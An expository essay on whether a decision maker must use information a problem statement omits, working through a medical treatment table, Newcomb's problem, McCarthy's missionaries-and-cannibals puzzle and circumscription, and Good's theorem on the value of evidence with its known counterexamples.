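# Whether a good decision maker must use information that the problem statement leaves out

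## What a decision problem states and what it can leave out

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the consequences of a choice are uncertain. Decision theorists usually begin with a decision problem, which specifies acts, states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities from which one can compute a best act. The problem statement is the words or formulas that present this specification to someone. That person generally knows more than the statement contains. A doctor given a table of treatment results, for example, also has the patient's file, remembers similar patients, and has some idea of who drew up the table and why. Omitted information is anything that bears on which act is best but does not appear in the statement. Whether a good decision maker must use it depends partly on what one takes a decision problem to be for.

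### A treatment table

A doctor has to decide whether to give a patient a drug. The patient may or may not have the illness it treats.

| | Patient ill (0.3) | Patient healthy (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 70 | 80 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 100 |

The rows are the acts the doctor can choose between. The columns are the states, conditions outside her control that determine what each act leads to. Each cell shows an outcome, such as a sick patient who goes without the drug. According to Thoma's *Decision Theory*, this layout has been standard since the statistician Leonard Savage's work in 1954.

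The figure at the head of each column is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The figure in each cell is a utility, which measures how much the decision maker wants that outcome. One method of assigning utilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, sets the worst outcome in the table at 0 and the best at 100. A decision maker who then gives "treated but healthy" a utility of 80 is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst.

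An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by the credence in the corresponding state:

EU(act) = Σ credence(state) × utility(act in that state)

The expected utility of treating is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 80 = 77, and that of not treating is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70. The standard theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility, so the doctor should treat. (As Schwarz remarks in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, "expected" is a slightly unfortunate word, because it means only a weighted average, and no patient ends up at 77.) The result depends on the doctor's credence of 0.3 that the patient is ill. If that credence is p, the expected utility is 80 − 10p for treating and 100 − 100p for not treating, so treating is better only when p is above 2/9, or about 0.22.

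The doctor's credence of 0.3 that the patient is ill is a prior, meaning a credence held before a given piece of evidence arrives. The usual rule for revising a prior is conditioning, which replaces each credence with the credence conditional on what one has learned. Suppose the doctor orders a test that comes back positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and the result is negative. Her prior credence that the patient was ill and would test negative was 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and her prior credence that the patient was healthy and would test negative was 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Her new credence in illness is therefore 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or about 0.05. Treating is now worth about 79.5 and not treating about 94.9, so she should not treat the patient.

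### The allergy

In the original table, without the test, there is no entry for allergies, but the doctor knows that this patient is allergic to the drug. Suppose that treating an allergic patient is worth −20 if the patient is ill and −10 if healthy, both worse than leaving a sick patient untreated. Treating is now worth 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × (−10) = −13, while not treating is still worth 70, so the advice changes from treating to not treating.

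The allergy changes the drug's effect on the patient, whereas the test result changes the probability of illness. Estimating that probability of 0.3 more carefully, however much care was taken, would therefore not have revealed the allergy.

The doctor doesn't have to be certain of the allergy, either. If her credence in it is a, and the 70 and 80 describe patients without it, treating is worth 77 − 90a (assuming that allergy and illness are unrelated), which falls below 70 once a exceeds 7/90, a little under 8%. If the 70 and 80 are instead averages over all patients, they already include some allergic reactions, and the calculation gives a different result. The doctor can't tell from the problem statement which patients the figures describe.

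By strict standards, the table was a bad one. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's rule that a description of an outcome is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer that outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. "Treated and healthy" fails this test because an allergic reaction would make it worse, but nearly every table anyone has written down fails too. Thoma applies the rule to her own opening example, a choice about whether to spend a year living on a boat that may not be seaworthy. She finds it "hopelessly underspecified" because she would also care how much money she had that year.

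Bradley's *Decision Problems* describes a trade-off in how much a decision table should include. A sparse table may omit something on which the decision depends, while a full one takes more time and effort than any real agent has. What belongs in the table also varies from person to person, since a feature is worth including only if it could change the choice and the decision maker can form some judgement about it. People therefore work with simplified problems, which Savage called small worlds, and these always leave something out.

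A doctor who had no way of knowing about the allergy wouldn't necessarily be choosing badly if she treated. Schwarz uses a well-known case to distinguish what is best given all the facts from what is best given one's information. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, you don't know which, and the water is rising. If you block the right shaft, all ten live, and if you block the wrong one, all ten die. If you block neither, one dies. You can be certain that blocking neither isn't the best act given all the facts. But it is the best act given your information, if you think the shafts are equally likely and want to save as many miners as possible, because it saves nine, while blocking one shaft saves five on average. The doctor's problem with the table is different, because she has information that the table leaves out.

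### Four kinds of omission

Omitted information comes in at least four kinds, and they call for different handling.

- A fact the decision maker knows: the doctor has read about the allergy in the patient's file.
- A fact about how the problem came to be posed: a diner in what he takes for a cheap restaurant prefers salmon to steak, hears that snails are on the menu, decides that the place must be better than it looks, and orders steak.
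- A possibility nobody has conceived of: the drug has a side effect of a type that medicine has not yet described.
- A fact about the decision maker's own dispositions: someone who buys fire insurance grows careless with fire.

Facts like the allergy are the easiest to deal with, at least in principle, because the doctor can redraw the table. The requirement that she do so, and reason from everything she has learned, is called total evidence.

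Encyclopedia.com's article *Decision Theory* gives R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's example of a diner choosing between salmon and steak. He has no intention of eating snails, but being offered them is evidence about the kitchen. A list of the two dishes, with the utility of each in a good kitchen and a bad one, leaves out this evidence, even though it would seem to contain all he needs.

An unconceived side effect is harder to fit into the decision table. Schwarz notes that a decision maker may reserve some credence for further possibilities, but that the table should then have extra columns for them. It is not obvious how to fill in a column headed "something I haven't thought of". Steele and Stefánsson discuss such cases as "limited awareness" in *Beyond Uncertainty*.

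The insurance example is a case of moral hazard, and Bradley uses it to show that a table can be faulty even when every cell is correct. The columns should be conditions that the choice doesn't affect, so "fire" and "no fire" don't qualify if buying the policy makes a fire more likely. The Encyclopedia.com article gives a starker example, of a man at a party who will have to drive home.

| | Accident | No accident |
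|---|---|---|
| Drink | −100 | 1 |
| Do not drink | −101 | 0 |

The table leaves out how drinking affects the driver's chance of an accident. It shows drinking as better by one unit in each column, so decision theorists say that drinking dominates, which looks like a conclusive reason to choose it. Suppose the probability of an accident is 1% if he stays sober and 5% if he drinks. Then the expected value of drinking is 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 1 = −4.05, and that of abstaining is 0.01 × (−101) = −1.01, so abstaining is better.

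Everyone agrees about the drunk driver. The agreement ends when an act is a sign of a state without having any influence on it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed your choice. If the predictor guessed that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it guessed that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty. You know all this, and you want as much money as you can get.

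| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick did not specify the predictor's accuracy, so anyone calculating expected utility has to choose a figure. We will assume that it is 90% and that utility is proportional to money.

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome of an act by the probability you would give it on learning that you perform the act. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so that act is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000. Taking both is strong evidence that it isn't, so that act is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. On this theory, you should therefore take one box. By the same calculation, you should do so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

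In causal decision theory, the value of an act depends only on what the act could cause. The predictor has already acted, so your choice can't change what is in the box. Let q be your credence that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. The second is larger by 1,000 for every value of q, so on this theory you should take both.

Those who take one box point out that people like them nearly always leave with a million. Schwarz presents the reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket is not a way to get rich. He also describes an argument based on missing information. In it, a friend who wants you to do well has seen inside the opaque box. Whether it is empty or full, she will advise you to take both boxes. Since you know what a better-informed adviser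 would recommend, it seems perverse to do anything else.

Awkwardly, evidential decision theory can also recommend paying to avoid information. Suppose the predictor will show you the contents before you choose unless you pay $100,000. Once you have seen them, taking both is better by $1,000 whatever you saw, and a predictor who expects that will probably have left the box empty. On the figures above, looking leads to an act worth 101,000, while paying not to look leaves you with 900,000 − 100,000 = 800,000, so an evidential decision theorist should pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lists, among recent arguments for the causal side, a 2024 result by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

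Evidential decision theory does better in more realistic cases, by using information that the problem statement leaves out. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In Schwarz's version, smoking adds 1 unit of utility and cancer subtracts 10. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Smoking is then worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so evidential decision theory appears to forbid a harmless pleasure. According to the tickle defence, however, a real person in this situation can feel whether she wants to smoke. That desire already gives her all the available evidence about the gene, and lighting the cigarette adds none. Her credence in cancer is then the same for both acts, so smoking is worth 1 more than abstaining. This verdict depends on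 her awareness of her own desire, which the list of credences and utilities doesn't include.

Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. Some, including Kment in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, think that neither theory gets every case right. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes one attempt at reconciliation, which holds that a rational person would train herself beforehand to be someone who takes one box, even though taking both is the rational act once the boxes are on the table.

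### Two tasks

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to get from a table to an act, but neither theory settles what should be in the table. Bradley says explicitly that maximising expected utility applies only after somebody has framed the problem, and that where nobody can draw up an adequate table the theory is "not false but inapplicable". So the doctor can't use either theory to decide whether her table should include the allergy. Treating is best according to the five stated numbers (0.3, 70, 80, 0 and 100), and her knowledge of the allergy doesn't change that calculation. But for her actual patient, treating is a bad mistake. When someone gives her the table and asks what she should do, is her task to solve the problem as stated, or to choose well in the situation it describes?

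## Reading a statement as a puzzle or as a practical problem

An old river-crossing puzzle clearly shows the difference between these two tasks. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote about it repeatedly between 1972 and 2003, while trying to work out how a program could reason with common sense. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river and find a rowing boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries there will be eaten. How can all six get across?

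The expected answer is a schedule of crossings. Saul Amarel, another computer scientist, wrote each stage as three digits: the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The group starts at 331 and wants to reach 000, and one solution is

331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

Two cannibals cross, one brings the boat back, two cannibals cross again, and so on for eleven crossings. There are only 32 combinations of digits, so a very simple program can find the answer.

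### The bridge upstream

In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of a 1980 paper, McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. You object that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, and he answers that it doesn't say there isn't one. You reword the puzzle to exclude bridges, and he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. You give up and tell him the solution, and he attacks that too, because the boat might leak or have no oars. When you add that the boat is sound and has oars, he brings up a sea monster.

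McCarthy calls this man an inventive dunce. His suggestions don't contradict anything in the puzzle, and he can keep making them long after you lose patience. McCarthy thinks it would be cheating to add that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it, since people solve the puzzle without being told so. The only wording without gaps might be an English translation of Amarel's digits. Some versions of the puzzle do try to close the gaps. In Racket's *Problem*, an exercise for users of the programming language Racket, the river is full of deadly snakes and fish, there is no way over without a boat, and the boat comes with two oars. These additions rule out swimming and bridges, but they don't rule out a leak in the boat.

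Telling the man to use only the information in the puzzle wouldn't help either, because no one can even start solving it without a good deal of information that it leaves out. It omits, for example, that boats can cross rivers and that people who stay on the bank are still there when the boat returns. McCarthy's *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978) contrasts the puzzle with a purely mathematical problem, finding the smallest whole number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways, where nothing depends on how actions change a situation.

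Some of the unstated information that a solver may use is quite specialised. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) lists about twenty variants of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, including one with four of each, which has no solution if the boat holds two. But if one missionary is Jesus Christ, everyone can cross, because he can walk on water. A solver may use that fact even though the puzzle leaves it out, but still may not use a bridge.

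McCarthy had already described two ways to read the problem in *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972), an unfinished memo. A man whom the missionaries ask for advice at the river would be inclined to ask whether there is a bridge, while a man reading a puzzle would dismiss that question as outside the spirit of the puzzle. We call these the practical reading and the puzzle reading. McCarthy also notes that the puzzle's solver moves the cannibals about without thinking much about what they want, whereas someone who met them in the jungle might have to think about it.

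By 1980 McCarthy had a more exact account. Puzzles come with a convention that nothing exists beyond what the text mentions and what follows from the text and common knowledge. Assuming this is "a rule of inference" in puzzles but only "a rule of conjecture" in life. The reader of the puzzle can conclude that there is no bridge and stop thinking about bridges, while someone at a real river can start by assuming there is no bridge but should be ready to drop that assumption.

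People have to make such conjectures, and some of them turn out wrong. McCarthy (2006), in *Information in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated the age of the earth from the time it would take to cool from a molten state. He first estimated 98 million years, then cut this to between 20 and 40 million. McCarthy considers the calculations correct, but Kelvin had assumed that the only sources of heat were those he could infer from the science of his day. Nobody knew about radioactive decay until Henri Becquerel discovered it in 1896.

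### Circumscription

McCarthy's formal version of the assumption is called circumscription. It is easiest to follow with one boat and three facts.

1. There is a boat.
2. A boat is usable for crossing unless it is abnormal.
3. A boat that leaks is abnormal.

A model is a complete description of a possible situation in which all the stated facts hold. The boat either leaks or doesn't, is abnormal or isn't, and is usable or isn't, which gives eight combinations. Three of them contradict fact 2 or fact 3, which leaves five models.

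| Leaks | Abnormal | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

In ordinary logic, a conclusion follows only if it holds in every model. "The boat is usable" fails in two of the five models, so the dunce is right that it doesn't follow. Circumscription keeps only the models in which as few things as possible are abnormal. Here it keeps only the top row, where nothing is abnormal. In that row the boat is usable and doesn't leak, so we conclude both.

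Suppose somebody adds a fourth fact, that the boat leaks. This removes the top three rows. The boat is abnormal in both remaining rows, so neither is preferable. It is usable in only one of them, so we have to withdraw the conclusion that it is usable. We can't yet conclude that it is unusable, either, since people might be able to bail it out as they row (another of McCarthy's variants). That conclusion would need a further rule, for instance that leaking boats are unusable unless something is abnormal about the leak.

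Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding a fact never removes a conclusion. A new fact can only rule out models, and whatever held in all the old models still holds in all those that remain. Circumscription is nonmonotonic because its conclusions need to hold only in the preferred models. If a new fact rules those out, other models become the preferred ones, and different things may be true in them.

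Written as a formula, circumscription adds one condition to the facts:

A(p, z) ∧ ∀p′ ∀z′ [A(p′, z′) → ¬(p′ < p)]

A stands for the facts, p for the property we want to minimise (being abnormal) and z for the properties we allow to change while doing so (leaking and being usable). p′ < p means that p applies to everything p′ applies to and to at least one more thing. So the formula means that the facts hold and that they can't be satisfied with a strictly smaller set of abnormal things. If we minimise the set of bridges instead, then until somebody mentions a bridge, we conclude that there is none.

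McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, introduced the "abnormal" predicate with birds, which normally fly, and ostriches, which normally don't. He applied it to separate aspects of a thing, so that a bird that is abnormal in its flying can still be normal in its feathers. (By the same device, an oddly painted boat would still float.)

Circumscription requires someone to choose what to minimise and what to let vary. In the boat example, if we hold leaking fixed, we can conclude only that the boat either leaks or is usable. McCarthy admitted that some choices produce unwanted results, such as concluding that there are no ostriches because nobody has mentioned any. He called his own way of telling a program what to minimise "somewhat unsatisfactory". Circumscription gives the puzzle reading a precise form, but a person still has to decide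 which omissions count as denials.

### McCarthy's objection to probabilities

A decision theorist may find all this unnecessary. Why not say that a bridge is improbable and leave it at that?

In 1980 McCarthy gave two objections to using probability here. He thought the whole situation, cannibals included, couldn't be regarded as having a probability, so it was hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation. More importantly, he thought people settle on the normal interpretation, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they consider such possibilities. They usually don't set up a sample space (the list of possibilities that are assigned probabilities) that includes a bridge. In 1985 he added that circumscription needs no fixed list of possibilities, since its axioms don't have to change when new cases turn up.

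Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued that probability is sufficient for reasoning under uncertainty, and that schemes such as default logic (another formal system for drawing conclusions that one may have to withdraw) make better sense in probabilistic terms. Cheeseman treats a probability as a measure of belief in a proposition given particular evidence. If someone tells you that a die is loaded but not which face it favours, your credence in a six should be 1/6 even without a record of past throws, though you should expect to revise it after some throws. By the same reasoning, a person can have a credence that there is a bridge without any statistics on cannibals and rivers, so I think McCarthy's first objection fails.

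The second is harder to answer. Where evidence doesn't fix the probabilities, Cheeseman recommends maximum entropy, which spreads credence as evenly over the possibilities as the known facts allow. He acknowledges that this treats the current information as complete, and says the advantage is that failed predictions then reveal what was missing. This is quite close to McCarthy's rule of conjecture. But maximum entropy can only spread credence over possibilities that someone has listed. Cheeseman discusses a case with five meaningless "concepts", each with probability 1/5, where splitting one in two changes every figure to 1/6. He replies that the arbitrariness disappears once the concepts correspond to real possibilities. That reply is fair for a die, whose faces anyone can count, but it doesn't help someone who has never thought of the bridge.

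The two approaches also differ in what happens to a conclusion when new information arrives. According to *Sequential Thresholds* (2013), conditioning isn't nonmonotonic, because the old probability was relative to the old evidence and is still correct relative to it. Learning of a leak doesn't refute "given that there is a boat, my credence that it is usable is 0.97", but it does make 0.97 the wrong figure to act on. The exception is the philosopher Henry Kyburg's proposal to accept a conclusion outright once it is probable enough, because one may later have to retract it.

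In practice, probabilistic reasoning also uses defaults. *Non-Monotonicity in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) describes a common one, which is to assign a case the probability for the most specific class with an available figure. Suppose 2% of boats leak, 10% of old boats leak, and this boat is old and spent the winter under cover. Without a figure for old boats kept under cover, one would use 10%, and drop it as soon as a better figure turned up. A doctor uses the same default when she applies the figure of 0.3 for patients in general to her own patient.

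Neither approach uses how common bridges are to explain why the puzzle has none. McCarthy observed in 1985 that a convention of communication can work even when the case it tells people to assume is rare. For example, people could agree to mention whether a bird can fly only when it can't, even if most of the birds they talked about couldn't. Similarly, crossing by bridge would still be a wrong answer to the puzzle even if nearly every river had a bridge within half a mile.

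### An exam question, a request for advice and a legal brief

The river puzzle appears in textbooks, and one version, *Exercise 3.11*, is worded so that students almost have to read it as a puzzle. They must formulate the problem "making only those distinctions necessary to ensure a valid solution". A student who brings in a bridge has not answered the question. Neither has a student who responds to an exam question about the doctor's treatment table by describing an allergic patient, because the right answer in the exam is to treat. Most people also read Newcomb's problem as a puzzle, and suggesting that one weigh the opaque box earns no credit.

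At the river, even the order of the crossings can matter in a way that it doesn't in the puzzle. In another of McCarthy's variants, there is a 1 in 10 chance that a cannibal alone in the boat will steal it. The puzzle has four solutions with eleven crossings, all equally correct. In the one given above, a cannibal rows alone four times, so if each trip is a separate risk, the plan works with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. It's safer to send one missionary and one cannibal first, have the missionary row back, and have a missionary row back again before the last crossing. A cannibal then rows alone only twice, and the probability rises to 0.81. (McCarthy gives 0.9, which counts the risk only once.)

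An adviser should think about the bridge as well. Suppose you assign a probability of 0.1 to there being a bridge half a mile upstream that everyone could cross safely. Going to look before using the boat raises the chance of success from 0.81 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.829. A gain of about two percentage points may not justify the walk, but it easily justifies asking someone who knows the river. Once the bridge is on the list, an adviser can use probabilities to weigh the evidence for it, whereas McCarthy himself said that circumscription doesn't weigh evidence and suits snap decisions.

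McCarthy uses a bird cage to illustrate how the law treats omitted information. If you build me a cage without a top and I refuse to pay, it won't help you to tell the judge that I never said my bird could fly. But if you put a top on the cage and I complain that you wasted money because my bird is a penguin, the judge will side with you, because the person who knows an unusual fact is responsible for mentioning it.

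So the judge treats "the bird can fly" much as a puzzle reader treats "there is no bridge". The lawyer who writes the brief can't, because the builder's lawyer may know what kind of bird it is. She needs to ask her client before arguing that any sensible builder would have added a top. Preparing a case involves a large amount of what the dunce tiresomely does with a puzzle, which is to look for whatever the statement fails to exclude. The lawyer therefore needs the practical reading while she gathers facts, even if much of her finished argument relies on what people may take for granted.

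### Telling which reading is wanted

It is easier to tell a practical problem from a puzzle by asking whether there is anything further to find out than by looking at the wording, since a frightened missionary and a puzzle book could use the same words. If the river is real, there either is or isn't a bridge upstream, whatever the missionary says. The puzzle has nothing upstream to check, and if its author adds a bridge, that makes a new puzzle.

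*A Lot of Concepts*, McCarthy's glossary of logical AI, similarly distinguishes bounded situations, where somebody has decided beforehand which phenomena to take into account, from common-sense ones, where nothing limits in advance which facts might be relevant. One of his bounded examples is MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that could represent diseases, symptoms and drugs but could not represent more than one patient. As McCarthy pointed out, nobody could tell it that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died. A doctor who heard that about her previous patient would want to reconsider before prescribing the same drug.

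The story around a problem is a less reliable guide. *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems* (1977) reports an experiment with four versions of the puzzle that had the same structure but different cover stories. The story did not affect how many legal moves people needed, but it greatly affected how many illegal moves they made. Perhaps some stories make the rules easier to remember. Since people treated the same rules differently depending on the story, a lifelike story is weak evidence that the person asking wants practical advice.

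How the asker will use the answer is a better guide to which reading he intends. If a colleague hands the doctor the treatment table and asks "what should I do?" with the patient waiting next door, her answer should account for the allergy. If he is checking whether the table gives sensible advice, he needs to hear that it recommends treating, and she will hide the fault he is looking for if she silently corrects for the allergy. When she can't tell which he wants, she can ask him, or she can say that the table recommends treating but this patient is allergic to the drug and shouldn't have it.

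## The requirement to use all the evidence one has

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known statement of the requirement of total evidence, which requires the doctor to take the allergy into account. He held that anyone who applies a probability to a real case should use the probability of the hypothesis given everything relevant she has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* reports that he placed this rule in the methodology of induction, which concerns how to apply inductive logic.

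Without this requirement, true statistics seem to support contradictory conclusions. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, describes Jones, who is between 55 and 60 years old. Suppose that 85% of people between 50 and 60 live at least another fifteen years, but only 75% of people between 55 and 65 do. Jones belongs to both groups, but his chance of living that long can't be both 85% and 75%. Carnap answers that neither inference used all the evidence, and that we should look for the figure for people between 55 and 60.

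### Ayer's question

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked what justifies preferring a probability based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells his example of a bet on a racehorse named Eclipse. On the view Ayer was criticising, a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, and the meanings of the sentences expressing them fix its value. Let p₁ be the probability that Eclipse wins given that the champion jockey rides him, and p₂ the probability given that fact and a great deal more about the race. Each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, and learning more does not make p₁ incorrect. Ayer's question is why everyone would rather bet using p₂ if neither figure is truer than the other.

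The case of Jones shows only that we must settle on one body of evidence, and a small one would be enough. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, imagines someone who lives in a sunny area where the chance of rain is 20%. The barometer has fallen, which raises the chance to 95%. He could avoid contradiction by ignoring the barometer and keeping the 20% forecast he likes.

Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, answered the question in 1931. Her example was a playing card lying face down. If you know only that it came from a full pack, the probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. If you also notice a mark on its back and know that only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards, the probability is 1/5. She argued that the second figure is better because it leads to better bets.

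Torsell illustrates her argument with a bag of coins. Red coins land heads with probability 0.8 and blue ones with probability 0.3, and the average for the bag is 0.5, so 40% of the coins are red. Suppose you win 1 each time you call a toss correctly. If you can't see the colours, you can expect to win 50 over 100 tosses, whatever you call. If you can see them, you call heads for the 40 red coins and tails for the 60 blue ones, and can expect to win 40 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.7 = 74. Hosiasson admitted that this answered a question about knowledge only from a pragmatic point of view.

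### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result in 1967. Suppose someone can choose an act now, or make a free observation first and then choose from the same acts. Good proved that observing first always has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of this result in the 1920s but never published it, and Savage proved one in 1954.

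The letter s stands for a state, a for an act and e for a possible result of the observation. P(s) is the credence in s, and u(a, s) is the utility of a in s. The expected utility of a after learning e is EU(a | e) = Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s).

1. Someone who chooses now takes the act with the highest expected utility, so Now = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).
2. Her present credence in a state is the average of the credences she would have after each result, P(s) = Σₑ P(e) P(s | e). Substituting this into line 1 gives Now = maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(a | e).
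3. Someone who observes first can take the best act for each result, so Later = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e).
4. Given any result, the best act for that result is at least as good as any other act b, so maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ EU(b | e).
5. Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding up over the results gives Later ≥ Σₑ P(e) EU(b | e) for every act b.
6. One such b is the act she would choose now, for which the right-hand side equals Now. Therefore Later ≥ Now.

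The average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. They are equal only if one act is best whatever the result.

Suppose the doctor can have the earlier test for free. It is positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The probability that a patient tests positive and is ill is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that a patient tests positive and is healthy is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. With the utilities from the treatment table, treating after a positive result contributes 0.27 × 70 + 0.14 × 80 = 30.1 to the doctor's expected utility. The other entries come from the same calculation.

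| | Positive (0.41) | Negative (0.59) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 30.1 | 46.9 | 77 |
| Do not treat | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Better act for each result | 30.1 | 56 | 86.1 |

Without the test, the doctor has to choose a whole row, and the better row is worth 77. With the test she can choose separately in each column, which is worth 86.1. The gain of 9.1 comes entirely from negative results, since she would have treated the others anyway.

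The test will leave some patients worse off, because the 3% who are ill and test negative now go untreated, an outcome worth 0 instead of 70. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns what the doctor can expect before she sees the result. Relevant evidence can also have no value. If a poorer test were positive for 60% of ill patients and 50% of healthy ones, a negative result would lower her credence in illness only to about 0.26. She would stop treating only below 2/9, so the test could never change her choice.

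One might object that Ayer had asked about probabilities, and Good only shows which probabilities to act on. Schurz replies that making a prediction is also an act, and its utility is the prediction's score. The doctor will be right 70% of the time if she predicts "healthy" for every patient, and 83% of the time (0.27 + 0.56 = 0.83) if she predicts whatever the test indicates.

### Evidence that is hard to put into words

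Good assumed that an observation leaves the observer certain of the result. Suppose instead that the doctor sees the test strip in poor light and is only 70% sure that it is positive. Her credence in illness should be a weighted average of the credences for the two results, 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.48. Philosophers call this Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes a proof by Paul Graves that Good's theorem still holds when people learn in this way.

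Skyrms shows more generally that it doesn't matter what kind of experience changes your credences, as long as you now regard the change as learning. He makes this precise with condition M, which requires that your present credence in a claim, on the supposition that your later credence in it will be x, is x. Your possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore average to your present one. With the original test, the doctor's credence in illness will move from 0.3 to 0.66 with probability 0.41, or to 0.05 with probability 0.59, and the weighted average is 0.3.

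The value of her best act falls steeply as her credence in illness rises to 2/9, and gently after that. A straight line between any two points on the graph of this value therefore never passes below the graph. So the average value at 0.66 and 0.05 is at least the value at 0.3, whatever made her credence change.

Ulysses violates condition M before he meets the Sirens. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he now thinks the rocks are dangerous even if it does, so he is right to have himself tied to the mast.

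### When it is better not to look

Good's proof depends on several easily overlooked assumptions. One is that the observation is free, and not only in money. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. If she reads a plot summary before choosing, she will know who the villain is and will prefer the biography. Schurz's explanation is that the information is not free. Schwarz adds that she learns both who the villain is and that she knows it. The second fact spoils the book, so the summary looks harmless in a model that includes only the first.

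Gathering evidence must also not change the states one is trying to learn about. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When it is time to light it, Costello says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago, a test that used up the match.

Looking can be evidence about the states even if it has no effect on them. In a case Schwarz calls Rain, you choose between a black box and a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, the black box contains $1 and the white box is empty. If she expected you not to look, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. Your credence that she expected you to look is 0.5, so without looking you will take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If you do look, you will conclude, whatever the weather, that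 she probably expected you to, and you will take the black box, which by your present credences is worth 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

In another of his cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take without further information, and has put $1 in that one. Someone offers you a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. You can expect $1 if you ignore the note and $0.90 if you follow it. The first line of Good's proof is wrong here, because if you have no idea which box you will take, each box seems to be worth $0.50, yet choosing between them is worth $1.

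Schwarz assumes causal decision theory in both cases. Evidential decision theory already had similar trouble, since its followers would pay not to see inside Newcomb's opaque box. Skyrms agrees that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory, but argues that it holds for the causal theory if the observation is free and does nothing except give information about the state. Schwarz calls that argument "hand-wavy". His cases seem to show that the causal theory needs a further condition, that neither choosing to look nor choosing without looking itself gives information about the states.

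Schurz would exclude all cases with such predictors. He argues that decision theory is about what people ought to do, and "ought" implies "can", so its advice is pointless if a past event has already determined the choice. But a prediction can be reliable without forcing the choice. Your friends may correctly predict that you will order coffee even though you could have ordered tea.

Good also assumed that the person will condition on the result and then choose the best act. Suppose the doctor might read the test backwards, treating patients who test negative and leaving the others untreated. From the table above, that would be worth 14 + 46.9 = 60.9. If she does this with probability c, the test is worth 86.1 − 25.2c, and she should refuse it if c exceeds about 0.36. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that there are good reasons to be uncertain whether one will condition,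 and that rationality can then require one to reject free and relevant information.

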